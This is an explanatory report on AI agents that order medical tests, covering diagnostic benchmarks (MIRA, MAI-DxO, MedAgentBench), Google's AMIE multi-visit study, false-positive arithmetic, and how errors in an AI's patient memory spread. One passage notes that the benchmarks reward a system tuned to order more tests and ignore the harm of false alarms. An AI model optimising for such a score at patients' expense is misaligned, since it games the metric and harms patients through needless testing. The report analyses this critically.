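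The team compared each set of orders with the tests in the hospital's record. MIRA requested 51.1 percent of the documented blood tests, compared with 28.3 percent for the board-certified physicians and 34.6 percent for the mixed group. In a typical case, the board-certified physician left out seven more of the documented blood tests than MIRA did. The pattern was different for scans. The table gives the number of patients, out of 311, for whom each side came closer to the hospital's record.

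| Measure | MIRA closer | Board-certified physician closer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests left out | 275 | 29 | 7 |
| Blood tests added | 106 | 186 | 19 |
| Scans left out | 22 | 45 | 244 |
| Scans added | 130 | 22 | 159 |
| Cultures and similar tests left out | 26 | 35 | 250 |
| Cultures and similar tests added | 48 | 20 | 243 |

MIRA's blood orders were more complete than the physicians', but they also included slightly more tests that the hospital had not done (a median of 13 percent of its orders, against 9 percent of theirs). Compared with the physicians, MIRA ordered fewer scans that the hospital had not done, but it also left out more of the scans that the hospital had done.

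The hospital's record is only a rough standard for judging which tests an AI system should order. Kather and his colleagues point out that some blood results in MIMIC-IV come from routine panels and may not have mattered for the patient, and that the choice between ultrasound and CT can depend on which machine is available. A system that requests half of the documented blood tests has therefore not necessarily missed half of the tests it should have ordered.

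### What the referees objected to

*Nature* published the referees' reports with the team's replies. One criticism was that the cases were too clear-cut, because every patient had one of eight known diagnoses and was admitted to hospital, whereas emergency departments also see many people with vague or overlapping complaints. Kather and his colleagues replied that the cases included all the patients' other illnesses, and that one listed 34 drugs. The team had dropped only 26 of the 600 cases it reviewed by hand, because key evidence, such as a chest X-ray from another hospital, was missing from the database. It also built 80 extra cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, some mild enough to treat at home, and MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission.

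This answers only part of the complaint, because the patients in the extra cases still had pneumonia or an embolism. No patient had chest pain from a strained muscle, so the study can't show how many tests MIRA would order before sending such a person home.

Another objection was that a real hospital would have done the tests marked "N/A" and reported values. The team called "N/A" a deliberate safeguard. To invent a result for a patient on 26 drugs, the software would need a reliable model of how those drugs and the patient's diseases interact, and any mistake would distort later decisions. Real tests also become unavailable, for example when a machine breaks down. This is a fair defense of the data, but the design has two side effects. Tests the hospital had not done could never mislead MIRA with a falsely abnormal result. "N/A" also hints that the treating physicians saw no reason for the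 test. The physicians in the study got the same hint, so it doesn't explain MIRA's lead.

A referee also noticed that GPT-4o ran both MIRA and several of the automatic graders, and warned that a model may favor answers written in its own style. In response, a board-certified physician checked samples of each kind of grading. The team reported very high agreement between the physician and the graders, with no bias in either direction. The objection hardly matters for the choice of tests, because ordinary software used fixed rules to count the matching blood tests, cultures and scans.

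Another referee questioned the number of blood tests, writing that an agent that gains accuracy just by testing more is not necessarily intelligent: "it is just expensive." Kather and his colleagues replied that MIRA requested only about half of what the hospital had done, that the extra tests it ordered compared with the physicians were cheap blood tests, not scans, and that some of the extra results, such as kidney function, make prescribing safer. They proposed adding an "economic steward", a second agent that would track costs and veto tests of little value. The referee accepted this. However, the team did not run MIRA with a limit on its tests, so nobody knows how much of its diagnostic lead came from having more results.

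The team could not rule out two problems. The simulated patient draws on a history that a clinician wrote up afterward, so it may describe its symptoms more clearly than a frightened person in an emergency department would. The team found no case of it disclosing a diagnosis prematurely in 933 conversations, or in 880 attempts to trick it into doing so, but this doesn't show that it describes symptoms realistically. GPT-4o may also have been trained on MIMIC-IV. The team considers this unlikely because access to the database requires registration, but concedes that MIRA's scores might be an upper bound.

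### MAI-DxO and the price of a test

Unlike MIRA, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) includes an estimated price for every test. The peer-reviewed study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. MAI-DxO has a language model simulate a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, challenge one another, and weigh what the next test might reveal against its cost. The panel then asks a question, orders a test, or commits to a diagnosis, and repeats the process after each new finding.

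The team tested it on two sets of cases, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), which quotes the paper. One set contains 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the other contains 325 emergency visits that ended in admission, from a companion database to MIMIC-IV. Each case opens with a short summary. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the file and reveals a finding only when the panel or the physician asks for it.

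| | Journal cases (% correct) | Emergency cases (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| Generalist physicians | 36.1 | 46.8 |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the journal cases. Without these materials, they got about 22 percent of the cases right. These cases are famously hard, and a generalist who met one in practice would usually refer the patient to a specialist, so the gap is weak evidence about everyday care. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap on those is still more than 33 points.

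Most of this accuracy comes from the underlying language model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 without the panel solved 78.9 percent of the journal cases, at an estimated $8,400 each. The panel added about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case. On the emergency cases, it made almost no difference to accuracy or cost. Weighing the price of each test therefore seems to help mainly with rare and puzzling illnesses, where there are many expensive tests to choose from. A primary care assistant would mostly handle ordinary cases, for which the panel has shown no clear benefit.

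MAI-DxO's estimated testing costs were between a third and a half of the physicians', according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). The system can run in several configurations, and the most accurate may not be the cheapest. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* mentions some that reached about 81 percent accuracy at less than half the testing cost of the AI systems used for comparison. These savings were all calculated from simulated cases, and no hospital has yet saved money by using the system.

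Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds* summarizes the limits listed in an earlier version of the study, a 2025 preprint. The prices were simplified US averages. The simulation ignored discomfort, waiting times, insurance rules and whether a test was available. It included no healthy people or people with mild conditions, so the rate of false positives was unknown. The 2026 paper adds emergency cases with more common diseases, but all of those patients were ill enough to be admitted to a hospital.

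Microsoft's benchmark also handles missing tests differently from MIRA's. When the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, the approach Kather's team rejected. This avoids the hint that "N/A" gives. But if the gatekeeper invents results that fit the true diagnosis, misleading abnormal values will be rarer than in a real laboratory. Microsoft planned to begin trials at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston within a couple of months of the paper, and those could show how the system performs on real results.

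### Entering the order correctly

MedAgentBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, mostly tests the second skill. It gives an agent 300 tasks that physicians wrote and a simulated FHIR server with the records of 100 patients. In one kind of task, the agent has to find a patient's last HbA1c result, a measure of average blood sugar, and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. The instruction already contains the medical decision, so the agent only has to find the right value, compare two dates and send a valid request.

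When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70 percent of the tasks. It completed 85 percent of those that only required looking something up, but 54 percent of those that required changing the record, such as placing an order. A later Stanford paper, *MedAgentBench v2*, reported that an agent built on GPT-4.1, with better instructions and tools, completed 91 percent. The same agent completed 98 percent when it had a memory of past tasks.

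That memory holds lessons from the agent's earlier attempts at such tasks, not information about patients. It is like a new employee's notes on how the ordering screen works. It would not help the agent recall that Mrs. Dunn takes ibuprofen, so the rise from 91 to 98 percent is no evidence that the kind of persistent memory described earlier makes ordering safer. The gain may also be smaller elsewhere, because the 300 tasks fall into only ten categories of very similar tasks, and a lesson from one failure can prevent many others.

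Entering orders is still the easier of the two skills, because software can check much of it. A server can reject a code that doesn't exist or a request without a patient. One of MIRA's referees made the related point that an agent limited to a fixed list of tests has less room to invent things. But these checks can't show whether the patient needed the test. Even with a 98 percent success rate, a clinic with 200 such tasks a day would have about four failures a day.

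### What a needless test costs

The harm of a needless blood test comes mostly from its result. Three numbers determine how far to trust a positive result: the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags), its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) and the prevalence (the share of the people tested who have the disease). Together they give the positive predictive value, the probability that a positive result is right:

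PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to 10,000 people and a fairly good test, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

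All three rows show the same test used on different groups of people. If a consumer assistant ordered this test for 10,000 members, 1 percent of whom had the disease, the test would correctly flag 90 people with the disease and wrongly flag 495 without it.

For a single patient, the equivalent of prevalence is the probability of disease before the test, which depends on the patient's history. Mrs. Dunn's history makes high potassium more likely, so a high result would be credible. In a healthy 30-year-old who takes no drugs, the same result would more likely come from blood cells that had burst in the tube and released their potassium. This is one reason an assistant that orders tests needs a good memory. If it has lost the record of Mrs. Dunn's ibuprofen, it will underestimate the chance that she has a problem.

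False alarms also add up across tests. Laboratories commonly set the normal range of a blood test so that 95 percent of healthy people fall inside it, which means that the test flags the other 5 percent. If a healthy person has *n* independent tests, the probability of at least one abnormal flag is

1 − 0.95*ⁿ*

For 20 tests this comes to 64 percent. Real blood tests are often related, so the true figure for a panel is usually somewhat lower. Seven additional independent tests would give about 30 percent of healthy people at least one extra abnormal result, which weakens the argument that MIRA's extra blood tests are harmless because they are cheap.

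An abnormal result often leads to another test, then a specialist visit and perhaps a procedure, a sequence physicians call a cascade. In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, Ganguli and colleagues (2019) used US Medicare claims to study cascades in patients who had an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before cataract surgery. This surgery is so safe that guidelines advise against routine testing beforehand. About 16 percent of these patients had at least one later test, visit, treatment or new diagnosis that the electrocardiogram could have prompted. Not all of these resulted from the test, since older people often see cardiologists anyway. Even so, the team estimated that the cascades cost Medicare up to $35 million a year, about ten times as much as the electrocardiograms themselves.

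Physicians ordered those electrocardiograms, and no comparable study of an AI system exists. The MIRA and Microsoft simulations could not have provided one, because a simulated case ends soon after the diagnosis, so no patient goes on to have an unnecessary biopsy.

### The test that nobody orders

Physicians also fail to order tests that patients need, possibly more often than they order unnecessary ones. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi et al., 2013) pooled 15 years of studies and found average rates of about 21 percent for overuse and 45 percent for underuse, although fewer studies measured underuse. Such omissions can delay a diagnosis. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh et al., 2013) examined 190 diagnostic errors and found that 57 percent involved a problem with ordering tests for further workup.

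These figures are the best argument for letting software order tests. A program that checks every record each night could find patients whose potassium tests are overdue, including those a busy clinician might overlook. MIRA requested more of the documented blood tests than either group of physicians, which is consistent with this hope.

MIRA's record on scans is less reassuring. In ten pancreatitis cases, the board-certified physician chose the scans that the hospital had done and MIRA did not. The reverse never happened. MIRA still diagnosed pancreatitis at least as well as the physicians, probably because the pain and a blood test are often enough for the diagnosis. But physicians also use ultrasound in pancreatitis to look for gallstones, a common cause that may require surgery. Omitting the ultrasound would not lower MIRA's diagnostic score, but it could leave gallstones undetected and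 the patient at risk of a second attack.

A system that orders fewer needless tests will usually miss more necessary ones, so its developers have to decide how to trade one error against the other. Let *p* be the probability of disease before the test, *B* the benefit of finding a true case, *H* the harm of a false alarm and *C* the cost of the test itself. Ordering the test is worthwhile when

sensitivity × *p* × *B* > (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) × *H* + *C*

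Leaving aside its cost, the test in the table is worth ordering for a patient with a 1 percent chance of having the condition only if finding a case is worth at least 5.5 times the harm of a false alarm. At 20 percent, finding a case has to be worth only about a fifth of the harm of a false alarm. Testing Mrs. Dunn clearly makes sense even if the probability is low, because untreated high potassium could stop her heart and a false alarm would usually mean a second blood draw. A whole-body scan for a healthy person is close to the opposite case, because cancer is unlikely and a false alarm may lead to surgery.

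Neither benchmark puts a realistic value on *H*, the harm of a false alarm. Microsoft's charges the system for *C*, the price of each test, but not for the biopsy that follows a false alarm. MIRA's simulated hospital returns "N/A" for any test that the real hospital never ran, which sets *H* to zero for that test. Both benchmarks penalize a missed test when it leads to a wrong diagnosis. A developer who tunes a system to score well on them therefore has good reason to make it order more tests and little reason to avoid false alarms in healthy people.

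## How does AI perform over several visits?

In the main study of this question, specialists rated Google's research system AMIE at least as highly as primary care physicians on nearly every measure, at each of three visits. But the patients were actors and clinicians had written the test results in advance, so the study can't show whether a mistake at one visit would have caused worse mistakes later. That is the main danger when one system both keeps the record and orders the tests.

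Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) first described this version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in a preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed study in June 2026. *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026), which appeared the same day as the *Nature* paper, presented the study as a step from one-off diagnostic conversations to long-term care.

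### How AMIE carries a patient's story forward

AMIE consists of two agents built on Google's Gemini language models. The dialogue agent chats with the patient and replies within seconds. Before each message, it works out what to ask or say next, then drafts and revises the reply. The management agent works more slowly in the background and writes the plan of tests, treatments and follow-up.

The agents share a stored state that consists mainly of a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan. The summary has ten text fields for information such as symptoms, medical history and drugs. Mrs. Dunn's ibuprofen would go into the field for drugs, which has no separate place for the source or date of an entry. At the next visit, AMIE's model receives this state and the full transcripts of all earlier conversations, with new instructions to discuss any results and ask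 what has changed. Three text chats are short enough to include in full, but over years of care a system would have to rely more on the summary.

The management agent bases its plans on a library of 627 clinical guidelines from two British sources, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice. It works in three stages:

1. It writes up to five search queries, and the software picks the best-matching guidelines, about six on average.
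2. While the search runs, it drafts four plans without the guidelines.
3. It merges the drafts into one plan with the full text of the guidelines in its input, and adds references to them.

The software forces the output into a fixed structure, which keeps the references in a valid form but can't ensure that a guideline supports the advice. The whole process takes about 80 seconds, so the plan can lag a few messages behind the conversation. AMIE therefore writes a final plan when the conversation ends.

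### One hundred patients, three visits each

*From diagnosis to treatment* (Liévin and Palepu, 2025) describes a study that used several visits to test whether AMIE could remember earlier conversations and adapt its plans to new symptoms and results. Clinicians in Canada and India wrote 100 scenarios, two for each of 50 conditions. One scenario in each pair was harder because the patient gave inconsistent information, had several illnesses, or both. For the second and third visits, each scenario included new symptoms, responses to treatment and test results.

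Twenty-one trained actors played the patients by text chat. The same actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, in random order. The physicians worked in Canada and India and had a median of nine years' experience after residency. Each physician saw the same patient for all three visits and could take notes and reread the earlier transcripts. After every visit, AMIE and the physician each filled in a questionnaire with their diagnoses and plan. Specialists in the relevant field then rated the transcripts and answers without knowing which came from AMIE.

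The preprint used one specialist's rating per case. During peer review, the team collected three ratings per case and used the median. The table shows the revised figures the team gave the referees, taken from the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. Each cell gives the percentage of favorable ratings for AMIE, then for the physicians.

| Measure | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
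|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| Plan free of significant error | 96 / 90 | 96 / 91 | 98 / 89 |
| Appropriate investigations recommended | 83 / 72 | 94 / 75 | 92 / 79 |
| Inappropriate investigations avoided | 91 / 82 | 91 / 86 | 88 / 90 |
| Investigations precise enough | 98 / 87 | 99 / 82 | 98 / 82 |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
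| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |

AMIE's plans were clearly more precise than the physicians' at every visit. A precise plan specifies the antibiotic, dose and duration, rather than just "prescribe an antibiotic". The format may explain some of this lead, since a language model can generate detail quickly and the physicians had to type theirs. In a clinic, the ordering software would fill in much of that detail for both.

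The choice of tests matters more. AMIE's 11-point lead in recommending appropriate tests at the first visit could be due to chance, but its leads of 19 and 13 points at the later visits probably aren't. AMIE's score also rose after the first visit, perhaps because the new results narrowed the possible diagnoses.

AMIE had no clear advantage at any visit in avoiding inappropriate investigations. About one in ten of its plans contained at least one investigation that the specialists considered inappropriate. This rate matters for a system that might order tests itself, especially since all these patients had an illness to find.

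The scores also depend on who did the rating. When a single specialist rated each case, AMIE was judged to have avoided inappropriate investigations at the second visit in 79 percent of cases. With three specialists, this rose to 91 percent. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the supplement to the *Nature* version, reports high agreement among the raters. But it measures only whether they agreed that AMIE did at least as well as the physician, and such agreement is easy to reach when AMIE and the physician often tie.

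One referee questioned why the difference between 100 percent and 98 percent was reported as highly significant. The team traced the result to a software fault that affected 5 of its 45 statistical tests, and corrected them.

AMIE did less well on a separate test of drug knowledge. With reference texts available, it answered 58 percent of the harder questions correctly, still more than the physicians' 48 percent. Mrs. Dunn's main risk is a combination of drugs, so a system with this score would need an independent check for drug interactions.

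### What the comparison leaves out

The scenarios described weeks or months of illness, but the actors came back after about two days. Palepu and colleagues think this probably helped the physicians, who still remembered the patient. The short gap also meant that almost everything that happened between visits concerned the main complaint, whereas a real patient might visit another clinic, change a drug and forget to mention it. The cases had definite answers and required little searching through old charts. The visits took place by text, so they left out tone of voice, appearance and physical examination.

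AMIE was not connected to a live health record or an ordering system. It wrote its orders as text in a plan, and some would have needed editing. For an invented patient with a rare adrenal tumor, a sample plan in the supplement requests both a comprehensive metabolic panel and a separate creatinine test, although the panel normally includes creatinine. Ordering software might flag the duplicate. A referee found that the same plan lacked a recommendation to consider genetic testing, an omission the software would be less likely to detect.

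The comparison also depends on how typical the 21 physicians were. A referee who read two full cases called one physician's conduct "highly questionable" for jumping to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis without further questions. The team reasonably replied that it had chosen the two cases to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, and that physicians vary in practice too. The physicians also worked outside the UK, but the specialists judged them partly against British guidelines. The team later agreed to release all the scenarios, which will let others check how realistic they are.

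The same referee noticed that AMIE's intermediate reasoning for a patient with depression included an irrelevant warning about heart attack and stroke. The warning did not reach the final plan. When asked how often this happens, the team said that finding out would require experts to read more than 1,200 long reasoning traces, and left it to future work. The frequency matters for a system with persistent memory, because irrelevant reasoning does little harm if the software discards it but may do more if the software stores it.

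The study also used an outdated model, Gemini 1.5 Flash with extra medical training. The team later reran the 100 scenarios with a simulated patient and an automatic grader, both built on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader rated 72 percent of the original AMIE's plans as appropriate, compared with 95 percent for plain Gemini 2.5 Flash with a basic prompt. The grader may have been biased toward its own model, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Adding AMIE's two-agent design to the newer model did not improve its score on this measure. Current systems would therefore probably do better than the published figures, and might not need the two-agent design.

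Palepu and colleagues say their findings do not suggest AMIE is ready for clinical care. Google has since tried AMIE with patients at a Boston clinic, but only before single appointments.

### How an error travels

The AMIE study's most important limit for a system that orders tests is that the scenarios fixed the results in advance. The second visit apparently opened with the same results whatever AMIE had ordered at the first. In real care, a test that nobody orders has no result, so a mistake in the system's memory can change the evidence it receives later. The AMIE study did not test this, so what follows is reasoning about how it could happen.

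Suppose that in mid-March Mrs. Dunn tells the assistant she stopped her ibuprofen for a few days because of an upset stomach. She has started taking it again, but the memory now lists it as stopped. On March 23, the system therefore doesn't move her blood test earlier or warn the physician about the drug combination. It orders the routine test for March 30, and her potassium comes back high, at 5.6 mmol/L.

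The only explanation in the memory is the higher dose of lisinopril. The system reports this to her physician, who cuts the dose back to 10 mg. Two weeks later her potassium is 5.1, and the system adds a new entry to the memory, "Does not tolerate lisinopril 20 mg". The entry lists two laboratory results as its source, both accurate. But a lower dose would have reduced her potassium whether or not she was taking ibuprofen, so the fall does not confirm the explanation, though it seems to. She is now taking less lisinopril, which protects her kidneys, and is still taking ibuprofen, which can harm them.

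Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. It gives the odds that she takes ibuprofen, once the high potassium is known:

new odds = old odds × P(high potassium | ibuprofen) / P(high potassium | no ibuprofen)

Suppose a high potassium result is three times as likely if she is taking ibuprofen. A physician who remembers a recent report of ibuprofen might start with a 70 percent chance that she is taking it, and a high result would raise this to about 88 percent. If the system's memory lists the drug as stopped and the system allows only a 1 percent chance that the entry is wrong, the same result raises the chance to about 3 percent. A system that treats the entry as certain starts at zero, and no potassium result can change that. Language models don't usually carry out this calculation, but a model that treats its memory as fact behaves much as if it had started at zero.

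A false entry can also prevent the test. If Mrs. Dunn reads out her husband's normal potassium result and the system files it as hers, it will close the task due on March 30. The system then won't order the test, so no abnormal result will arrive to contradict the entry. At her next visit, the memory will show a normal potassium after the dose increase, which looks more reassuring than no entry.

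Test errors can also enter the system's memory. A system that records a healthy person's falsely high potassium as a disorder may then order a check every month. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a falsely abnormal result, independently of the others, the chance of at least one more in 12 months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. A second abnormal result would seem to confirm the disorder, although it came only from repeated testing.

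AMIE's instructions, printed in the supplement, show how a wrong fact could persist in a system of this type. The model must leave the patient summary unchanged if no new information has arrived, which prevents details from drifting as it rewrites the summary. It must not ask questions it already has the answers to, and when it revises a reply, it must remove anything that directly conflicts with its information about the patient. These two rules spare patients from repetition and contradiction. But if the summary wrongly states that Mrs. Dunn has stopped ibuprofen, the instructions discourage the model from asking the question that would reveal the mistake.

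Other instructions work against this. AMIE must ask about changes at each follow-up, and its summary may include only what the patient has explicitly mentioned, with possible diagnoses stored separately. AMIE can also still read the earlier transcripts, so it could notice that Mrs. Dunn had said "for a few days". Nobody has reported how often it catches such a mistake. Even after catching one, a model may still keep the conclusions it drew from the mistake, as in *STALE*. In this case, the supposed intolerance of lisinopril would remain.

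### How fast could false facts build up?

A simple calculation shows why three visits are too few to answer this. All its inputs are illustrations, not measurements. Let *p* be the probability that a visit adds a serious false fact to a record that has none, and let *c* be the probability that a later visit corrects a false record. If nobody corrects anything, the share of records that hold a false fact after *n* visits is

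1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With *p* at 2 percent, this reaches 21.5 percent after 12 visits. If later visits do correct errors, the share *f* changes from one visit to the next as follows:

*fₙ* = (1 − *c*) *fₙ₋₁* + *p* (1 − *fₙ₋₁*)

The first term covers false records left uncorrected at the visit, and the second covers sound records that become false. The share of false records stops rising at *p*/(*p* + *c*), where corrections balance new errors. With *p* at 2 percent and *c* at 30 percent, that is 0.02/0.32, or about 6 percent.

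| Visits | No correction | 5% corrected per visit | 30% corrected per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 16.6% | 6.2% |
| 24 | 38.4% | 23.6% | 6.2% |

After three visits, a system that never corrects its errors would have about six false records in 100, and one that corrects 30 percent of them at each visit would have about four. A study the size of AMIE's could hardly detect this difference, but it would be obvious by the twelfth visit.

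The long-run share depends only on the ratio of *p* to *c*, so halving the rate of new errors or doubling the rate of correction would eventually bring it from 6 percent down to about 3. Only faster correction also shortens how long each error lasts, which is 1/*c* visits on average. When *c* is 30 percent, that is a little over three visits, or about ten months for someone seen every three months. That may be acceptable for a wrong family history, but an error that hides rising potassium could kill Mrs. Dunn well before then.

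The assumption that every error has the same chance of correction is the one most likely to mislead. The dose of lisinopril appears in the clinic's record, at the pharmacy and on the bottle, so an error there should be found fairly soon. Ibuprofen bought without a prescription appears in none of these places. Suppose that half of all new errors have a 60 percent chance of correction at each visit and the other half have none. The average is still 30 percent, but about 13 percent of records would hold a false fact after 12 visits, and the share would keep rising. Errors that persist because they lead to missed tests are likely to be in the half with no chance of correction.

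The model also treats a record with one false fact the same as a record with five, although one error can lead to another. In Mrs. Dunn's case, the wrong entry about ibuprofen led to a wrong entry about lisinopril. The value of *p* is also unlikely to stay constant. A longer record gives the AI more old values and relatives to mix up, but also more material for checking a new entry. The value of *c* will be low if correction depends on patients alone, since many overlook errors in their records or don't report them.

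### Does more data correct errors or entrench them?

New data can correct a false entry in the system's memory or reinforce it, depending on whether the data would have arrived regardless of what the memory contained. A pharmacy record, a blood test ordered by another clinic, or the patient's answer to an open question such as "What do you take for pain?" can contradict a false entry. A test that the system orders because of the entry, and then interprets in light of it, is much weaker evidence, and ten such results may add little more than one.

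This is another reason for caution about AMIE's steady scores. The new information at its second and third visits came from a script and did not depend on anything AMIE had stored or ordered, and under those conditions more data should help. Physicians can also interpret each new result in the light of an early mistake, but a second physician who takes a fresh history has a much better chance of avoiding this than a second AI agent that reads the same memory.

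Designers could keep the system's memory from influencing some sources of evidence. The system could order essential monitoring on a fixed schedule after a dose change, so that a mistaken memory entry can't cancel a test unless the EHR contains a matching laboratory result. It could store "potassium 5.6 on March 30" separately from "caused by lisinopril", so that the result is kept if the explanation turns out to be wrong. It could also ask again about facts that only the patient can confirm.

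Fixed schedules produce some needless tests, and repeated questions tire patients. The referee who tried AMIE already complained that it asked many questions, like a medical student. It makes sense to repeat only questions whose answers could change the next test or treatment. Each time Mrs. Dunn's potassium test is due, for example, the system would ask what she takes for her knee, even if its memory already has an answer.

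## What happens after a test is ordered?

A test order helps a patient only if she gives the sample, the laboratory analyzes it, and someone reads the result, acts on it and tells her. People already fail often at these steps. In a US audit of more than 20,000 results, about three in ten abnormal ones had no record that anyone told the patient on time. No published study appears to have followed an AI agent's orders through all of these steps, so the evidence comes from human clinicians, telehealth and ordinary record software.

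### From the order to the laboratory

Software can order the same test twice without any mistake in medical judgment. Suppose the ordering tool requests a potassium test for Mrs. Dunn and the clinic's server creates the order, but the connection fails before the confirmation comes back. An agent that receives only an error may send the request again. Programmers usually prevent duplicate orders by giving each request a unique identifier, so that the server recognizes a repeat.

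An identifier doesn't help if Mrs. Dunn's physician already ordered potassium on March 20, because the two requests are separate. The system has to search for open orders before ordering the test, including panels that contain potassium under another code. But blocking every repeat would also be dangerous, because Mrs. Dunn needs a second test within days if her first result is high.

An order can also fail to reach anyone. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, describes how this happened at a VA hospital. Clinicians using the hospital's new record system could pick a destination that the software did not recognize. The software accepted their signature, showed the order as complete, and put it in a queue that the hospital's staff didn't know existed. The software failed to deliver more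 than 11,000 orders between October 2020 and June 2021. VA reviewers later identified 149 adverse events, which they classed as 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

The VA's deputy secretary mainly blamed human error and objected that about 77 percent of the orders were for radiology and did not count as unfilled. The inspectors replied that staff still had to deal with each of these orders, and that the VA's older system would have prevented anyone from signing an invalid order.

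An AI agent could easily miss this kind of fault, because it would receive the same sign of success as the clinicians and might mark its task as done. A physician may notice the missing result when the patient returns, but an agent will notice only if its developers have programmed it to check.

### The patient who doesn't come

When software orders a test between visits, the patient is usually at home and has to make a separate trip, as after a virtual visit. *Test Ordering and Completion During Virtual vs In-Person Annual Visits* (Ganguli, Daley and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,887 virtual checkups in New England with 18,660 similar in-person ones by the same clinicians. Patients completed 93.7 percent of the laboratory tests ordered in person, typically on the same day. For virtual visits, the completion rate was 16.3 percent lower, or about 78 percent, and the median wait was 15 days.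 For Mrs. Dunn, a 15-day wait from March 23 would mean a blood draw on April 7, eight days late.

*Completion of Recommended Tests and Referrals in Telehealth vs In-Person Visits* (Zhong, Amat and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap for colonoscopies, heart stress tests and dermatology referrals. Patients completed on time 58 percent of those ordered in person and 43 percent of those ordered by telehealth. People who choose virtual visits may differ from others in ways neither team could measure, and an assistant that sends reminders might get more orders completed than a video call does. Still, a developer should expect many of the system's orders to remain unfinished.

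The system's memory can hide a missing test result. If the system stores "potassium ordered March 23" and closes the task, the next session will show nothing left to do. The task has to stay open until a result arrives.

Samples and reports go missing as well. *Therapeutic turnaround times for common laboratory tests in a tertiary hospital* reports on 418 blood tests that researchers followed in Kenya in 2018. The results of 62 never reached the clinical team. For 20 of these, the laboratory had finished the analysis, but nobody printed the result or someone mislaid the printout. Fully electronic reports would prevent those 20 losses, but they would not stop samples from clotting or going missing on the way to the laboratory.

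### The result that reaches the wrong record, or no reader

A result that carries the order's identifier can be matched to the right chart automatically, but a faxed report from an outside laboratory may have only a name and a date of birth. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) lists a commercial product that reads incoming faxes and matches laboratory results to charts, with no peer-reviewed evaluation. Matching errors are a serious concern even without AI. The VA's safety team ranked an identifier problem that affected record matching among the three greatest risks of the new system.

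A correct result can also mislead when the software compares it with the wrong earlier value. Mrs. Dunn's potassium was 4.9 on March 2 and 5.6 on March 30, a rise of 0.7. If the system has filed her husband's 5.5 under her name and compares the new result with that, the rise appears to be only 0.1, and a program that flags sudden rises won't flag it.

Then someone has to read the result. Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, studied 88 VA investigations of late diagnoses in which technology played a part. In 64 of them, the main failure was inadequate follow-up of an abnormal result. Where the team could calculate the delay, the median was six months. The investigations cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often results go astray, but they do show how it happens:

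| Problem | Cases (of 88; many had several) |
|---|---|
| Someone received a notification and did not act on it | 34 |
| Too many notifications | 20 |
| No adequate cover for absent staff | 18 |
| The software sent no notification | 15 |
| Unclear who should follow up | 11 |

In one case, biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave. In another, imaging results went to a resident who had finished the rotation and left. Results of a test that an AI agent orders could be missed in the same way, because laboratories normally return results to the requester. If the requester is software, the results may sit in a database until something restarts the program.

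Estimates of how often clinicians miss results vary widely. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites studies in which follow-up was inadequate for from 6.8 percent of abnormal-result alerts to 62 percent of abnormal glucose screening tests. Part of the spread comes from differences in setting and in what counts as follow-up. A narrower measure is whether the clinician knew of the result. *Patient- and system-related barriers for the earlier diagnosis of colorectal cancer* cites record reviews of potassium and other blood tests, where 2 to 18 percent of cases had a significant abnormality and no sign that a clinician was aware of it.

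Patients may not learn their test results even when the clinician knows them. VA policy gives staff 7 days to tell patients about abnormal results that need action and 14 days for other results. *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients* (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022) reports an audit of 20,156 randomly chosen results from all 141 VA facilities. Staff met the limit for 70.8 percent of abnormal results, with rates at individual facilities ranging from 45.5 to 93.9 percent. The audit relied on documentation, so it may have missed some phone calls. But in a separate survey of 213,464 patients, 8.2 percent said the office never followed up with their results.

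These figures are a fair standard for judging an AI service, but not a high one. They also mean that designers cannot rely on the common assumption that a result will reach the patient once it reaches a clinician's inbox.

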